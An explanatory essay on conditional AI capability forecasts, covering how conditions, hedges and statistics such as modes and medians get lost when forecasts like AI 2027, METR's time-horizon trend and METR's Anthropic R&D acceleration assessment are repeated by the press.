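# Conditional AI capability forecasts: how their conditions get lost when repeated, and how to state and track them

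## What is a conditional forecast?

A conditional forecast is a claim about how likely something is if something else turns out to be true. Many public claims about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) are conditional forecasts. A researcher, company or forecasting group names a year by which AI will be able to do some job, assuming that investment continues, that bigger systems keep getting better, or that no government slows the work. People who repeat the claim tend to keep the year but often leave out the assumption.

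Suppose a researcher says, "AI will do X by 2030 if training compute keeps growing", where training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building an AI system. A newspaper then prints, "AI will do X by 2030." The researcher made no claim about what happens if chips run short in 2027 and compute stops growing, but the newspaper's version covers that case too. A reader who expects the chip shortage can agree with the researcher and still think the newspaper's version is false.

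### Outcome, condition and two probabilities

A capability forecast is a claim about when AI will be able to do some stated thing. In this example, the outcome, A, is that AI can do X by the end of 2030, and the condition the forecaster assumes, C, is that training compute keeps growing. The conditional forecast is how likely A is among only those possible futures in which compute keeps growing. It is written P(A|C) and read as "the probability of A given C". The overall forecast, P(A), is how likely A is across all possible futures, including those where C fails. A forecaster who has only P(A|C) therefore cannot state P(A) without also judging how likely C is and how likely A would be without it.

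Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores probability forecasts from the public, gives an example in *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023). Its forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if Bing did not. Their overall forecast therefore had to lie between 44% and 56%, so quoting the 56% alone would have made them sound more pessimistic about Alphabet than they were. The 12-point gap measures how much the condition mattered to their forecast, but it doesn't prove that Bing's growth would cause the fall, since some third factor might drive both.

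A much larger exercise also produced a conditional date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. But respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the abstract keeps this condition in an opening clause, "If science continues undisrupted". So 2047 is the year in which P(A|C) reaches 50%, and the estimate does not cover scenarios such as a war that shuts down research for a decade.

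The same survey also asked, without that instruction, when machines could take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why two such similar questions drew answers about 70 years apart. The missing assumption is one possible reason, but the occupations question also followed a series of questions about particular jobs, and respondents may have read the two wordings differently. The missing assumption could explain the whole gap only if respondents were very pessimistic about the future of science.

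*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives the 2047 date without its condition, both in its summary and in its passage on surveys. It also changes the outcome slightly by describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, whereas the survey had told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption".

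### Conditions, hedges and statistics

A hedge is a word or number that expresses uncertainty, such as "may" or "40%". It is different from a condition, though the two are easily confused. "AI may do X by 2030" has a hedge but no condition, while "AI will certainly do X by 2030 if compute keeps growing" has a condition but no hedge. Someone repeating a forecast that has both can drop either one and keep the other.

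A recent forecast from the AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes estimates of when AI will reach various milestones, contains both a hedge and a condition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) "will likely arrive" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. "Likely" is the hedge, and the words about a slowdown are the condition. Their next sentence does not repeat the condition when it gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives before 2028.

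Twelve days later, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli disputed the forecast in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli (2026) reported the 35–65% range correctly but left out the condition about a slowdown. The next sentence dropped the probability too, summarizing the forecast as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". Dropping the probability matters because, at the low end of the range, the forecasters thought TED-AI by then was more likely not to happen.

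People who repeat a forecast can also leave out which statistic its date represents. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 43% spread thinly over later years. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, falls in 2030. If a reporter quotes the mode this year and the median next year, the forecast will seem to have moved three years later even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

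A less familiar statistic, the result of running a model once with median inputs, can cause the same problem. Forecasters who build computer models of AI progress often do not know the right value for each input, so they give each one a range. They can run the model thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges and take the median result, or they can set every input to its median and run the model once. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a project has two independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so a single run with median inputs gives a total of two years. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 36%, and the true median for the project is six years.

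The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists modal year, median arrival date and arrival date with median parameters in separate columns. The distinction mattered because several newspapers had just compared the group's old modal year with the arrival date from a new run using median parameters.

### "If C" and "only if C"

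Some conditional claims identify a condition that would be enough to make an outcome likely. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in around a year, conditional on a software-only singularity. This is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software so quickly that progress takes off without better hardware. In notation, P(A|C) is high, where A is superintelligence within about a year and C is the software-only singularity. A person can accept this claim and still doubt that the feedback loop will ever start. The claim also doesn't rule out reaching superintelligence more slowly, with many more chips.

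Other claims are that A requires C. Tadepalli reports a common argument among people who expect slow progress, that the step from SAR to TED-AI depends on things outside AI research, such as the ability to collect data in other fields. In its strict form, this means TED-AI is very unlikely without such data, so P(A|not C) is close to zero. It doesn't determine P(A|C), because the data could all be available by 2028 and TED-AI could still be decades away for some other reason.

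So neither kind of claim implies the other. Suppose A has a 90% chance with C and a 70% chance without it. Then C is nearly sufficient for A but not necessary. If instead A has a 15% chance with C and no chance without it, C is necessary but far from sufficient.

The difference matters because dropping the condition distorts the two kinds of claim in opposite directions. "A soon, if C" becomes "A soon", while "no A without C" becomes "no A". For example, someone may hold that AI will not reach human level without a world model, a learned internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. One careless listener will report that this person thinks human-level AI is impossible, and another that this person thinks world models will produce it, though the person claimed neither.

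### Forecasts, scenarios and goals

Climate scientists distinguish between scenarios, projections and forecasts. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the United Nations' climate science panel (the IPCC), defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, and expressly distinguishes it from a forecast. Scenarios "do not ascribe likelihoods" (IPCC, 2007). A projection is a climate model's output for a given scenario, and the World Bank defines it as conditional on assumptions about society and technology that may not come true. In the terms used here, the scenario is C, and a projection with a probability attached is a P(A|C). Under the IPCC's definition, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely".

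By that test the best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, is a hybrid. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called its month-by-month story of AI development both their best guess and "one of many possible futures". Unlike climate scenarios, it was meant to be accurate as a prediction. But the year in the title was only Daniel Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the launch, Scott Alexander put the other team members' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". A story with that many steps is also bound to be wrong somewhere, even if its final date is right.

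The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. The 13-year gap between the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* therefore doesn't mean that the group's forecast has slipped, because 2027 was a best guess and 2040 is part of a policy recommendation.

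A company's goal is different again, because it is a statement of what the company will try to do, and a company may sensibly try for something it expects to miss. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* kept the word "goal" in its headline and quoted Altman's warning that "We may totally fail at this goal". Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, restated the aim in the plain future tense.

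OpenAI has since announced that it met the earlier target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and reports success "according to our measurements". This is evidence of real progress, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's skill at forecasting, because Altman gave no probability that could turn out too high or too low, and the company set the target, defined the term and did the measuring.

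### Where the condition sits

How well a condition survives repetition depends partly on where its author put it. The safest place is the sentence that gives the date, and Grace and colleagues put theirs there in their abstract. Lifland and colleagues did the same in the body of their November post, with a footnote attached, but readers first see the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which has a sort of hedge in "Looks Like" but no condition.

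Conditions also appear pages away from the numbers they apply to. Sarma and colleagues say in their introduction that their analysis largely assumes that current trends in investment, scaling (improving AI with more computing power, data and training) and improvement will persist. They list what might break the trend, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and regulation. But the introduction comes after the summary, where a busy official will find the dates. The summary also recommends that forecasters build their work around conditional questions.

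A condition is even harder to see when it is inside a model. For one estimate, Eli Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs in which AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, a figure they derived from a report by the independent evaluator METR. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. The February 2027 date therefore depends on the 1.7 figure and on the model being a good one, which its builders do not take for granted. In January 2026, Lifland's personal median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

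The AI Futures Project calls such adjusted personal estimates "all-things-considered" forecasts and describes them as forecasts of what will happen in the world, which sounds like P(A). However, the November 2026 forecasts with that label are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Sometimes the condition isn't stated at all, and a conditional forecast then reads the same as an overall one. In January 2025 Kokotajlo wrote, "I still have 2027 as my median year for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across the board). The estimate may have allowed for wars, market crashes and government bans. Or Kokotajlo and readers at the time may all have assumed that none of these would happen, and seen no need to mention it.

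### Resolution and annulment

The difference becomes clear when someone resolves a forecast, which means deciding, by rules fixed in advance, whether the event happened. Metaculus resolves an ordinary yes-or-no question as Yes or No, or as Ambiguous if nobody can establish the facts. If a conditional forecast's condition did not hold, Metaculus annuls the forecast, cancelling it without a score. In the platform's own example, forecasters say how likely rain is tomorrow if it rains today, and how likely it is if today stays dry. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the "if dry" forecasts. If tomorrow is then dry, the "if it rains" forecasts resolve No and are scored as usual.

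If compute stops growing in 2027 and AI still cannot do X at the end of 2030, the researcher's forecast is annulled because its condition was not met. The newspaper's version, which is attributed to the researcher, resolves No because it omits the condition.

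## Which conditions do AI timeline claims rest on?

Published timelines depend on several conditions besides growth in training compute, the condition in that example. Forecasters also assume that present trends continue, that someone finds a missing component, that AI speeds up AI research, that enough chips and money remain available, and that nobody deliberately slows the work. A single forecast date can depend on all of these, though its author may mention only one.

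### Present trends continue

The trend that forecasters extrapolate most often comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software and research tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and tested AI systems on the same tasks. They modelled a system's chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the time a person needs, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and h and β are fitted to each system. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance is 50%, so h, the "time horizon", is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every 207 days.

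OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times longer, or about six and a half doublings. Extrapolating at 207 days per doubling, models would reach that horizon in 3.7 years, around the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is later, in mid-2029, because o3 was ahead of the fitted line.

Kwa and colleagues state two conditions for their dates, which hold "if the trend continues and observed performance trends generalize to real-world tasks". Their 80% interval, mid-2028 to mid-2030, covers only noise in the measurements and choices of method. They write in a caption that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world tasks, "which are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". The interval therefore describes P(A|C) and does not account for the chance that C fails.

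"The trend continues" can also mean either the long-run trend or the recent one. Systems from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and at that pace the horizon would reach one month in late 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes choosing between the two trends in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and forecast 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, though with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

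The doubling time might also get shorter. In a METR note on the measure's limits (2026), one of the study's main authors points out that the AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for this. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, extends the same METR trend and, more plainly than most forecasts, labels its dates "an extrapolation if the fitted trend continues, not a forecast of product replacement".

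The past trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The condition about real-world tasks has weaker support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that benchmark scores imply on METR's scale with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

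A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by two to three years, but the forecast would otherwise be right. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tasks, where systems did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that progress on real work follows a slower trend. Judgment may be a particular weakness. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

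Benjamin Todd's case for fast progress looks at what causes the trend. He first published it in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026, as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* Todd names four drivers:

- pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text
- reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers
- more time to think about each question
- scaffolding, the memory and tools that turn a model into an agent

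Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says the core claim was that all four would keep working through 2028, which so far they have.

Even if these drivers work, reaching AGI also depends on the gains from reinforcement learning carrying over to tasks where nobody can quickly judge an answer. Reinforcement learning is strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Todd treats the possibility that the gains may not carry over as the strongest objection to his case, and replies that AI is improving at messier tasks too, from a lower starting point.

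80,000 Hours quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in January 2026 that "if the exponential continues", AI must overtake people at nearly every task within a few years. "The exponential" could mean compute, revenue or task length, and one of these could slow while the others kept going. The same month, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported Amodei's prediction that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, but gave no condition for it.

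### Someone finds a missing component

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, doubts that these trends lead to human-level AI. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs," he said at Davos, referring to the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

His argument has two premises. The first is that an intelligent agent needs a world model, a component that predicts the effects of its actions, so that it can compare plans before acting. The second is that language models can't make these predictions and won't learn to, because text leaves out most of how the physical world behaves.

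The first premise is about what human-level AI requires, and it includes no date. If a laboratory built a good world model in 2027, human-level AI could follow in 2029 or in 2060 without contradicting it. The claim that human-level AI won't come from language models therefore doesn't imply that it is far off.

LeCun's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive are separate from his view of what kind of system will achieve it. In 2025 he said it was "several years" away. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his more cautious estimate from April that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were "on a good path" to it. 80,000 Hours cites the "several years" remark as a sign that even a prominent critic now expects AGI fairly soon, but doesn't mention that he expects a different kind of system to get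 there.

Meanwhile, systems built on language models have done things that few people expected. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

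LeCun had answered this kind of evidence before the autumn's results. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview with Gamble, an investor whose firm backs AMI Labs, he said language models were "just never going to get there" on everyday common sense and planning. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". In July he named household robots and fully self-driving cars among the things still missing, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

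Because of the exception, the Riemann proof does not refute him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, adds that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and so does not show that AGI has arrived.

Two less famous results are more of a problem for LeCun's argument. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months GPT-3.5 could say fairly consistently that the object would move, and GPT-4 did so easily. And in 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours using only what was on the screen, which takes some planning and some ability to predict what a move will lead to. Although a video game is much simpler than a kitchen, both results count against the second premise more than the first. Perhaps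 intelligence does need a world model and language models can learn one, in which case LeCun would be right about what human-level AI requires but wrong about which systems can have it. 80,000 Hours, for example, expects agents to develop a causal model of the world as they practise tasks in it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also thinks something is missing, but he is less certain. "Maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs before we'll get to AGI," he said at Davos, and listed learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. That figure appears to allow for the chance that the breakthroughs don't come, so it is an overall forecast rather than one conditional on them. Repeating it without mentioning the breakthroughs leaves out his reasoning but doesn't change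 what the number means. Cutting "by training LLMs" from LeCun's sentence distorts it much more, because it leaves a claim that human-level AI is impossible. Kahn opens by saying both men asserted that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, which is firmer than Hassabis's "maybe". By June Hassabis was saying, "We're only a few years out now."

Others single out continual learning, the ability to keep learning while doing a job. 80,000 Hours cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI cannot learn most jobs without it and that achieving it will take a larger breakthrough. Todd counters that more pretraining, along with models that can take in more text at once, might be enough without that breakthrough.

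All these arguments leave open whether people or AI would make the breakthrough. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the sceptical view, in which current systems fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the design that would reach it. If the second claim is wrong, AI could develop the missing component itself.

### AI speeds up AI research, and the gains compound

Todd states this condition explicitly: "If AI tools can provide enough assistance to human AI researchers", a feedback loop could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. The loop starts with faster coding, which speeds up research and so produces better AI, which speeds up coding further. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and if the trend continues, the figure will reach 20 times in 2028.

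One way the argument can fail is that faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it back. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the researcher's output increases by a factor of about 1.8. Even infinitely fast coding would only double output until AI can do the other half of the job too.

The other difficulty is that new ideas get harder to find. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each new generation makes researchers 1.5 times as fast. If each generation is also 1.2 times as hard to build as the last, the next one takes 9.6 months and the one after it 7.7, so progress accelerates. If each is twice as hard as the last, they take 16 and 21 months, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research by the same factor.

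Evidence that AI helps researchers is therefore not enough to establish the loop. Sarma and colleagues point out that growing automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much acceleration has already happened at one company, but a forecast that relies on the loop also depends on the acceleration causing further acceleration.

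### Data, chips, power and money do not run short

Each of Todd's drivers needs ever larger inputs. 80,000 Hours expects companies to increase the compute available for training at least threefold each year until 2028, and expects shortages to begin around 2030.

Limits on chip production could sharply slow the growth of AI compute. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to them, so AI cannot take over much more of the existing supply. Further growth will need new factories, which need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. On Todd's pessimistic estimate, those machines would let chip production grow by only 20% a year from 2029, while the chips improve by 30% a year. Together, these would increase compute by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3). At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes more than ten years, compared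 with about four when compute triples each year.

Electricity could become a constraint at about the same time. AI chips may use 4% of US power by 2028, and another tenfold expansion would raise that to 40%.

A shortage of training data could also limit progress. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can now generate more training data by having models solve problems and keeping the correct solutions, and Todd thinks this largely removes the shortage. But the method works best where a computer can check the solutions, so it depends on the same assumption that gains will carry over to messier work.

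A forecast of powerful AI assumes that funding will continue, but this condition is partly circular, because funding will continue only if AI is becoming powerful roughly on schedule. Scaling up training another hundredfold would cost trillions of dollars, which companies could afford only if AI were earning trillions by then.

Todd states part of this condition, expecting rapid progress "unless there's a collective agreement to slow down, or a major economic disruption". A footnote cites one possible disruption: in February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories, though Todd thinks progress could continue for a while on chips already installed. The extrapolation by Kwa and colleagues also depends on chips, but that assumption is implicit in "if the trend continues". They mention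 that slower growth in compute could slow the trend.

### Nobody deliberately slows down

Besides the technical arguments above, a calendar date assumes that developers will be allowed to build the AI and will choose to. Todd's main forecast begins with the condition "Absent a major pause" and gives very roughly a 40% chance of transformative AI within a few years, a 30% chance of a slower route that gets there before 2036, and a 30% chance of something else, including much longer waits. But the article's introduction puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at "higher than 50%" without mentioning a pause.

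The AI Futures Project's November forecast has a similar condition. Kwa and colleagues do not discuss one, and they name only technical factors as likely to change their trend: training models to act as agents, growth in compute, and the automation of AI research.

Forecasts that assume nobody intervenes are useful because a government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what would happen if it did not. An overall forecast already includes the forecaster's guess about what the government will decide. However, an alarming forecast that assumes no intervention may help cause a slowdown, which would make the assumption false.

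### Which assumptions drive the disagreement?

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement about timelines to three questions, which they call cruxes. One is whether scaling current designs is enough to reach AGI. Another is how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level, which depends largely on the research feedback loop. The last is how fast AI will spread through the economy. They sort forecasters by their answers:

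| Position | Main assumptions | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current designs are enough with small improvements, and AI speeds up AI research | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift, nearer end | Scaling continues, but AGI also needs some new designs | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift, sceptical end | Deep learning hits fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | AI may advance quickly, but businesses adopt it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

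The first three positions differ mainly over which component is missing, and their dates are up to several decades apart. The economic sceptic forecasts a different outcome, and can agree with the scaling maximalist about when AGI will exist but disagree about when its effects will appear in employment figures.

LeCun doesn't fit the table well. Sarma and colleagues place him among the paradigm-shift advocates, but they also quote his 2024 estimate that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". That estimate points to the early 2030s, sooner than either paradigm-shift row, although he warned that it could take much longer. The belief that a new design is necessary leads to a forecast of the 2050s only if the forecaster also believes that the design will be slow to arrive.

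The table is a useful summary of opinion but weak evidence about how much each belief changes a forecast date. Language models drafted most of the review, with people directing and checking them, and the review describes itself as not systematic. The positions are idealised, and nobody surveyed forecasters to see whether changing one belief would change their dates by the amount shown.

The review also gives little attention to money and deliberate slowdown, treating them mostly as background assumptions or as things that could delay adoption. Two forecasters could therefore agree on all three cruxes and still give dates ten years apart, because one expects governments to intervene and the other does not.

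## How were conditions lost in the reporting of AI 2027 and of METR's 2026 findings?

For more than a year after it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. When newspapers reported in January 2026 that the group had pushed back its dates, it responded with a list of their errors, mostly about probabilities and statistics. The newspapers could not have preserved a condition about slowdowns, because the group had not yet decided whether its forecasts had one.

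A November 2026 forecast that drew on new findings from METR stated its condition. Some people who repeated the forecast kept the condition and others left it out. People who repeated METR's own report were about as inconsistent in keeping its ranges and qualifications.

### The reported delay

The *AI 2027* team never agreed on a single date for AGI. When the scenario was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. According to the AI Futures Project's record of its past estimates, Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022, and it was still 2027 in January 2024, when the group began its first draft. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025. The year in the title was therefore his median when the group began writing, but only his most likely year by publication.

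Over the next nine months both medians moved later, Kokotajlo's to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035, so there was a real delay to report. Kokotajlo had already written in November 2025 that things were "going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The group also built a new computer model of AI progress, and the January articles were largely about that model.

*The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* had "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The forecast dates were for AI milestones such as AGI, so the *Inc* and *Mirror* headlines changed the predicted outcome as well as the level of confidence. *The Guardian*'s headline kept some uncertainty with "possible", as did *The Independent*'s with "could".

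The AI Futures Project sorted the mistakes by type and said which outlets had made them, including *The Washington Post*:

| Outlet | Implied confidence about 2027 | Compared old mode with a run on median inputs | Compared old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| *The Independent* | – | Yes | – | Yes |
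| *Inc* | Yes | – | – | – |
| *Daily Mirror* | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| *The Washington Post* | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column covers the group's online model, which opened with Lifland's median settings. Four outlets reported the dates it displayed as Kokotajlo's, although the settings were labeled as Lifland's in the top-left corner. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

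Together, these mistakes can make a modest revision look dramatic. Suppose a reporter compares the 2027 in the title with Lifland's January 2035 median and announces a delay of seven and a half years, counting from the middle of 2027. One year of that is the gap between Kokotajlo's mode and his median, both from April 2025. About two and a half years reflect a change in Kokotajlo's view. The remaining four are the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, which were already three years apart when the scenario came out. The newspapers used the model's output instead of Lifland's personal median, so their figures were different, but according to the group, they mixed the same kinds of quantity.

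The title is partly to blame, because a detailed story called *AI 2027* looks like a prediction about 2027. A reader who stops at the title would not guess that Kokotajlo and Lifland both had median forecasts later than 2027. The group says that it stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario and was never confident that AGI would arrive that year. It has also added a paragraph to the foreword to make this clearer.

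That is a good answer to the charge of false certainty, but a weaker one to the charge that the group made the wrong comparison easy. The group partly accepts the second charge. It calls the comparison wrong, but admits that it had not given its new mode or its old medians much prominence. A journalist who wanted to compare the old and new medians in January would have had to search for the old one.

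### A condition the forecasters had not settled

Nothing on the January list concerns a condition. The reason became clear in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that the group had never made clear whether it was forecasting when AI milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody held development back. The group's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. In practice, its members had not thought much about the question, and some had assumed there would be no slowdowns.

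The AI 2027 team then made their forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how much of a slowdown there might be. They edited the supplementary materials to match.

In the January episode, then, the condition was lost before the forecast reached any newspaper. For some of the forecasters the number was P(A|C), but a careful journalist who looked up what the AI Futures Project then meant by "all-things-considered" would have reported it as an overall forecast, P(A).

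It also makes the group's own record harder to interpret. A forecaster who stopped allowing for a slowdown would give earlier dates without having learned anything new about AI. The August post reports that timelines had become slightly shorter. Some of that change could come from the new condition, except among forecasters who had assumed no slowdown all along.

The condition appears in brackets directly before the results in the August summary. The results are forecasts of when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Each forecaster also gave a date by which they were 90% sure it would arrive, and Lifland's was October 2070. Because the condition excluded government action, all of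 the spread in these dates reflects doubt about the technology.

Six weeks later the condition was missing again, this time from a sentence of Kokotajlo's own. On 30 September he told a US Senate subcommittee about the companies' plans to automate AI research. He said it was unclear when they would succeed, but "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028" (as printed in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

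The number matches his August forecast, which gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. A senator deciding whether to slow the companies down would want to know that this forecast assumed they would move at the fastest feasible pace.

### What METR measured

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time positions. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

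This is a measurement of the recent past, so it needs no assumption about what governments or companies will do next. But it has limits that a retelling can lose in much the same way as a condition. One is the phrase "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks with clear answers. Another is the range. Bot Mutiny gives these figures from the report:

- METR's overall judgment was about 2 times the old rate, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.
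- Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Adding other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4.

METR offered two explanations for the last figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

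METR was less certain about the cause of the speed-up than about its size. It guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. It thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not have reached the same figure.

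### How the measurement travelled

The Associated Press published a story the same day. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports in the line under its headline that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That line keeps the central estimate, the word "around" and the fact that an independent group made the analysis, but it describes something broader than METR measured. Scoring higher on well-specified tasks is one part of developing AI systems. The original comparison was also with a period of about nineteen months.

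A short piece can include much more of the detail. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, which takes about two minutes to read, Lorica (2026) gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the lower figure of 1.4, calls the 80% tentative, and mentions the redactions. Lorica also warns that the result may not carry over to more complex real-world work, but still describes the finding as significant.

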